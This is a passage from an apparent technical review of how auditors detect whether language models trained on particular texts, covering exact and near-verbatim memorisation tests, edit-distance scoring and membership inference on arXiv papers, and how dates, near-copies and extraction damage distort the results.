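Every copy adds the same amount to the completion rate, but an auditor who counts only exact copies will plot rates of 4%, 10% and 70% against 1, 10 and 40 copies. A single copy then seems four times as effective as it is. Memorisation also seems to speed up after ten copies, since the completion rate rises sevenfold while the count rises only fourfold. The error at the low end matters more for papers, because it makes a model look able to memorise a question from one exposure.

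Counts of exact matches also depend heavily on the length of the text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted passages from six famous novels in the training data of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Most passages had a stable count up to 40 words, but for some the count dropped by a factor of ten or more after about 25 words, where the formatting of the copies began to differ. A 140-word paragraph typically had no matches, although both corpora contain many copies of these books. The same search would presumably find even fewer long passages from papers, which have more equations, notes and page breaks than novels.

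Nik Khah then tested whether the counts predict how well a model has learned a sentence. The test compared the losses of an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size on 747 sentences, to see whether the model whose training data had more copies of a sentence predicted it better. Among sentences from the same novel, the rank correlation was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for models of about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Nik Khah concludes that exposure affects loss only slightly at ordinary numbers of copies.

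Errors in the counts could partly explain a weak correlation between a sentence's exact count and how well the model remembers it. Most copies of a sentence from the middle of a novel are in complete copies of the book, so two such sentences from one novel should occur about equally often. If their exact counts differ, it may be because a curly quotation mark or a line break kept some copies from being counted. Such a change would have little effect on what the model learned, so the correlation with exact counts could be close to zero even if the model remembered the book fairly well. Nik Khah acknowledges that the counts understate exposure, but does not estimate how much this weakens the correlation.

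### Comparing the output with the wrong copy

An auditor normally compares a model's output with the clean text of a paper. If the model memorised a damaged copy, it may reproduce the damage, and the audit may miss the memorisation because the output doesn't match the clean text.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that exact matching is too strict a definition of memorisation. They built a filter that stops a model from producing exact copies of its training text. The model still output memorised text when they changed the style of the prompt slightly, and sometimes when they left the prompt unchanged. An exact completion test would have found no memorisation, so they also count near-copies, which they identify with BLEU and edit distance.

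Liu and colleagues use a similar rule, which is easy to apply to the tank question:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose an auditor gives a model the first sentence of a question and counts the completion as successful if it is more than 90% similar to the correct continuation, which has 215 characters. The model recites the rest of whichever copy it learned.

| Copy the model learned | Characters to change | Similarity to the clean text |
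|---|---|---|
| "Tauk" for "tank" and 284 for 234 | 2 | 99% |
| "Fi" lost from three words | 6 | 97% |
| Line number after every ten words | 16 | 93% |
| Another column's text after every seven words | About 200 | About 50% |

All four outputs fail an exact comparison, and the first three pass at a 90% similarity threshold. But the output from the copy with line numbers passes only if the auditor lets the model finish the question. Completion tests usually stop after a fixed length, and the line numbers take up some of it. An output that stops at 215 characters contains 16 extra characters and lacks the last 16 of the question, so the similarity falls to about 85%. The auditor can avoid this by allowing a longer output and scoring the part that best matches the question.

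The best-known case involving research papers is GPT-3's completion of the 1950s papers with "vegetative electron microscopy". This completion does not match the papers' actual text, but it is much better evidence of training on a bad extraction than a correct completion would have been, because a model could hardly arrive at the phrase from a knowledge of microscopy. There seem to be no other published audits that score a model's output against damaged versions of papers.

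Like the edit-distance search described earlier, near-verbatim scoring accepts a different problem with the same wording but new numbers. The auditor could require the numbers to match separately, but would then reject a real copy with a misread digit. A better solution is to collect the different versions of the paper, run each PDF through several extraction tools, and compare the model's output with every extraction. If the output has the same line numbers or missing letters as one extraction, that is strong evidence about where the model's copy came from. The auditor should also try prompts taken from the damaged versions, since a clean opening may not prompt the model to continue a damaged copy.

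### Membership inference on arXiv papers

Completion tests detect only text that the model can recite. Membership inference can in principle detect weaker signs that a text was used in training, but it needs a fair comparison between members (texts in the training data) and non-members (similar texts outside it). For arXiv papers, copies and publication dates both interfere with that comparison.

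Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, sampled 1,000 arXiv papers from the Pile's training set (members) and 1,000 from its test set (non-members). They kept up to the first 200 words of each paper and tested five methods on Pythia models. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text, and another subtracts a second model's loss to allow for how difficult the text is. With the largest model, at 12 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.519 to 0.555.

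It is hard to tell whether a model trained on a particular document, partly because models usually train on each document only about once, in a very large corpus. Another reason is that the non-members, the documents left out of training, shared text with the training data. On average, 39.3% of the 7-grams in an arXiv non-member occurred somewhere in the Pile's training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUC rose to between 0.715 and 0.787.

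Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, give good reason to doubt that this proves membership inference works once the auditor has removed the copies. They trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members by counting words, without using the language model. Any success it has must come from differences between the two groups of texts.

| arXiv non-members | AUC of membership inference | AUC of word counts alone |
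|---|---|---|
| Random papers from the Pile's test set | 0.519 to 0.555 | 0.502 |
| The same, with at most 20% overlap | 0.715 to 0.787 | 0.730 |
| Papers from after the end of OpenLLaMA's training data | 0.68 | 0.690 |
| Papers from the first month after that date, with members from the last month before it | Close to 0.5 | 0.534 |

Word counts alone do about as well as membership inference in the second and third rows. Removing non-members that overlap with the training data leaves an unusual set of papers, and a method can recognise these without detecting whether the model memorised the papers it was trained on. Duan and colleagues warn against using this filter to build a benchmark. With a looser filter, which removed non-members with over 80% of their 13-grams in the training data, word counts scored 0.501 on arXiv papers. The looser filter seems safer, though it leaves more damaged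 copies among the non-members.

The figures in the third row come from a dataset that Meeus and some of the same colleagues built for an earlier method. They now conclude that the method's apparent success could have come from dates. The most useful words for the classifier included years, which occur in citations. A dataset of arXiv abstracts, which seldom contain years, still gave an AUC of 0.596, partly because words such as "github" had become more common.

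Duan and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the Pile's arXiv papers with newer ones. The AUC was 0.723 for non-members from August 2020, soon after the Pile's arXiv collection ends, and 0.795 for those from June 2023. A threshold set on newer papers can therefore flag far too many older non-members as members. With the method that uses a second model, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the June 2023 papers flagged 37.3% of the older non-members.

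The average 7-gram overlap was 39.3% for the older non-members and 22.7% for the August 2020 papers, and it fell only slightly further by June 2023. Duan and colleagues attribute the rising AUC to changes in topics, dates and terminology, and acknowledge that overlap explains little of the rise after August 2020. Copies might explain part of the initial drop, because other authors and websites had years to quote or repost the older papers before the Pile's builders collected their data, but had no such time with the August 2020 papers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and small differences in how the researchers collected the newer papers could have had a similar effect.

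Researchers have proposed several ways around the date problem. Comparing adjacent months, as in the last row of the table, works well for arXiv, which receives over 10,000 papers a month, but the auditor has to know when the training data ends. This method also doesn't remove copies. If the training data ends in February, a paper first posted to arXiv in March may already have been on its authors' website, and the audit could label it a non-member even though the model trained on it.

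Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, reach the same conclusion about dates using Wikipedia articles, and propose testing a whole dataset at once instead of single texts. Combining many weak scores can reveal a difference that no single score shows. But small formatting differences can also add up, so the suspect and comparison papers should go through the same extraction tool.

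The problem has persisted in newer work. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method that needs only a model's output. One of its test sets, WikiMIA-24, uses a later cutoff date than the original to separate old and new Wikipedia articles but collects them in the same way. According to the paper, it probably has the same date problem.

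### Near-copies among members and non-members

Even when the dates match perfectly, a near-copy can skew the result in either direction. Duan and colleagues took arXiv texts from the training data and replaced between one and 25 tokens with random ones. They used a threshold at which 10% of real non-members would be classed as members. At that threshold, the loss method classed none of the altered texts as members. With the second model as a correction, 0.7% of the texts with a single changed token were classed as members.

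These results suggest that an auditor who tests a model with text from a PDF could conclude that a paper was absent from the training data when the model had learned its LaTeX version. But the size of the effect is surprising, since one random token among up to 200 words should change the average loss only slightly. Random tokens also disrupt the test more than many extraction faults would.

An altered text can score low for reasons unrelated to memory. Nik Khah made non-members by changing one word in sentences from novels, such as "house" to "cottage". In over 90% of pairs, the model found the original more probable because the author's word was the better choice, and the difference was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times. Extraction damage must have a similar and probably stronger effect, because "tauk" is improbable in any sentence. If the members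 in a test come from LaTeX and the non-members from PDFs, a method could separate them well by detecting damage.

The opposite error occurs when the auditor tests a clean paper that was not in the training data but whose near-copy was. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, using news stories that several sites had published in slightly different forms. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B many times, with and without each story and its near-copies. For each story, they used the models trained on neither the story nor its near-copies to set a threshold that should wrongly flag the story only 1% of the time.

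When the training data contained a near-copy of a story but not the story itself, the test still flagged the story 99.7% of the time, or 61% of the time with a single threshold for all the stories. Stories without near-copies had a false positive rate of only 1.2% in a similar test with a nominal rate of 5%, so the near-copies were responsible for the errors.

The researchers then deduplicated the training data using MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.8 and retrained the model. Among stories whose remaining near-copies had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate was still 92%, against a nominal 5%. Similarity was measured on runs of five tokens, so a copy with about 4% to 8% of its tokens damaged at random would fall in this range. Paraphrases with little shared wording raised the rate only to 10%, which agrees with the finding that shared wording contributes more to memorisation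 than shared meaning does.

For a collection in which only some absent texts have near-copies in the training data, the overall false positive rate is

(1 − π) × a + π × b

where π is the share with near-copies, a is the rate for texts without them and b is the rate for texts with them. If a fifth of the absent papers had another version in the training data, and the rates for news stories applied, the auditor would wrongly flag 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 99.7%, or about 21%. This is 20 times the intended rate.

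That calculation is too pessimistic for most papers. The news experiment used fine-tuning, which leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining. In the Pythia models that Duan and colleagues tested, even the training papers themselves were hard to detect, so near-copies are unlikely to have produced many convincing false positives. The risk is greatest when developers fine-tune a model on a small collection of papers, or repeat papers many times late in training.

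Yiyong Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report whether a model was exposed to some version of a text, and make no claim about the exact version unless they can rule out near-copies. Their test for exposure to some version had an AUC of 0.98 on the news stories. When papers quote a benchmark question, auditors normally need to know whether the model saw any version of it, rather than the exact one.

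Authors who want to prove that a developer used their own copy of a paper could add a unique sentence to it. Meeus and colleagues tested this idea on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens that included planted sequences. When each sequence was repeated 1,000 times, the best membership inference method reached an AUC of 0.70. With ten repetitions, which is closer to the number of copies a paper might have, no method exceeded 0.58.
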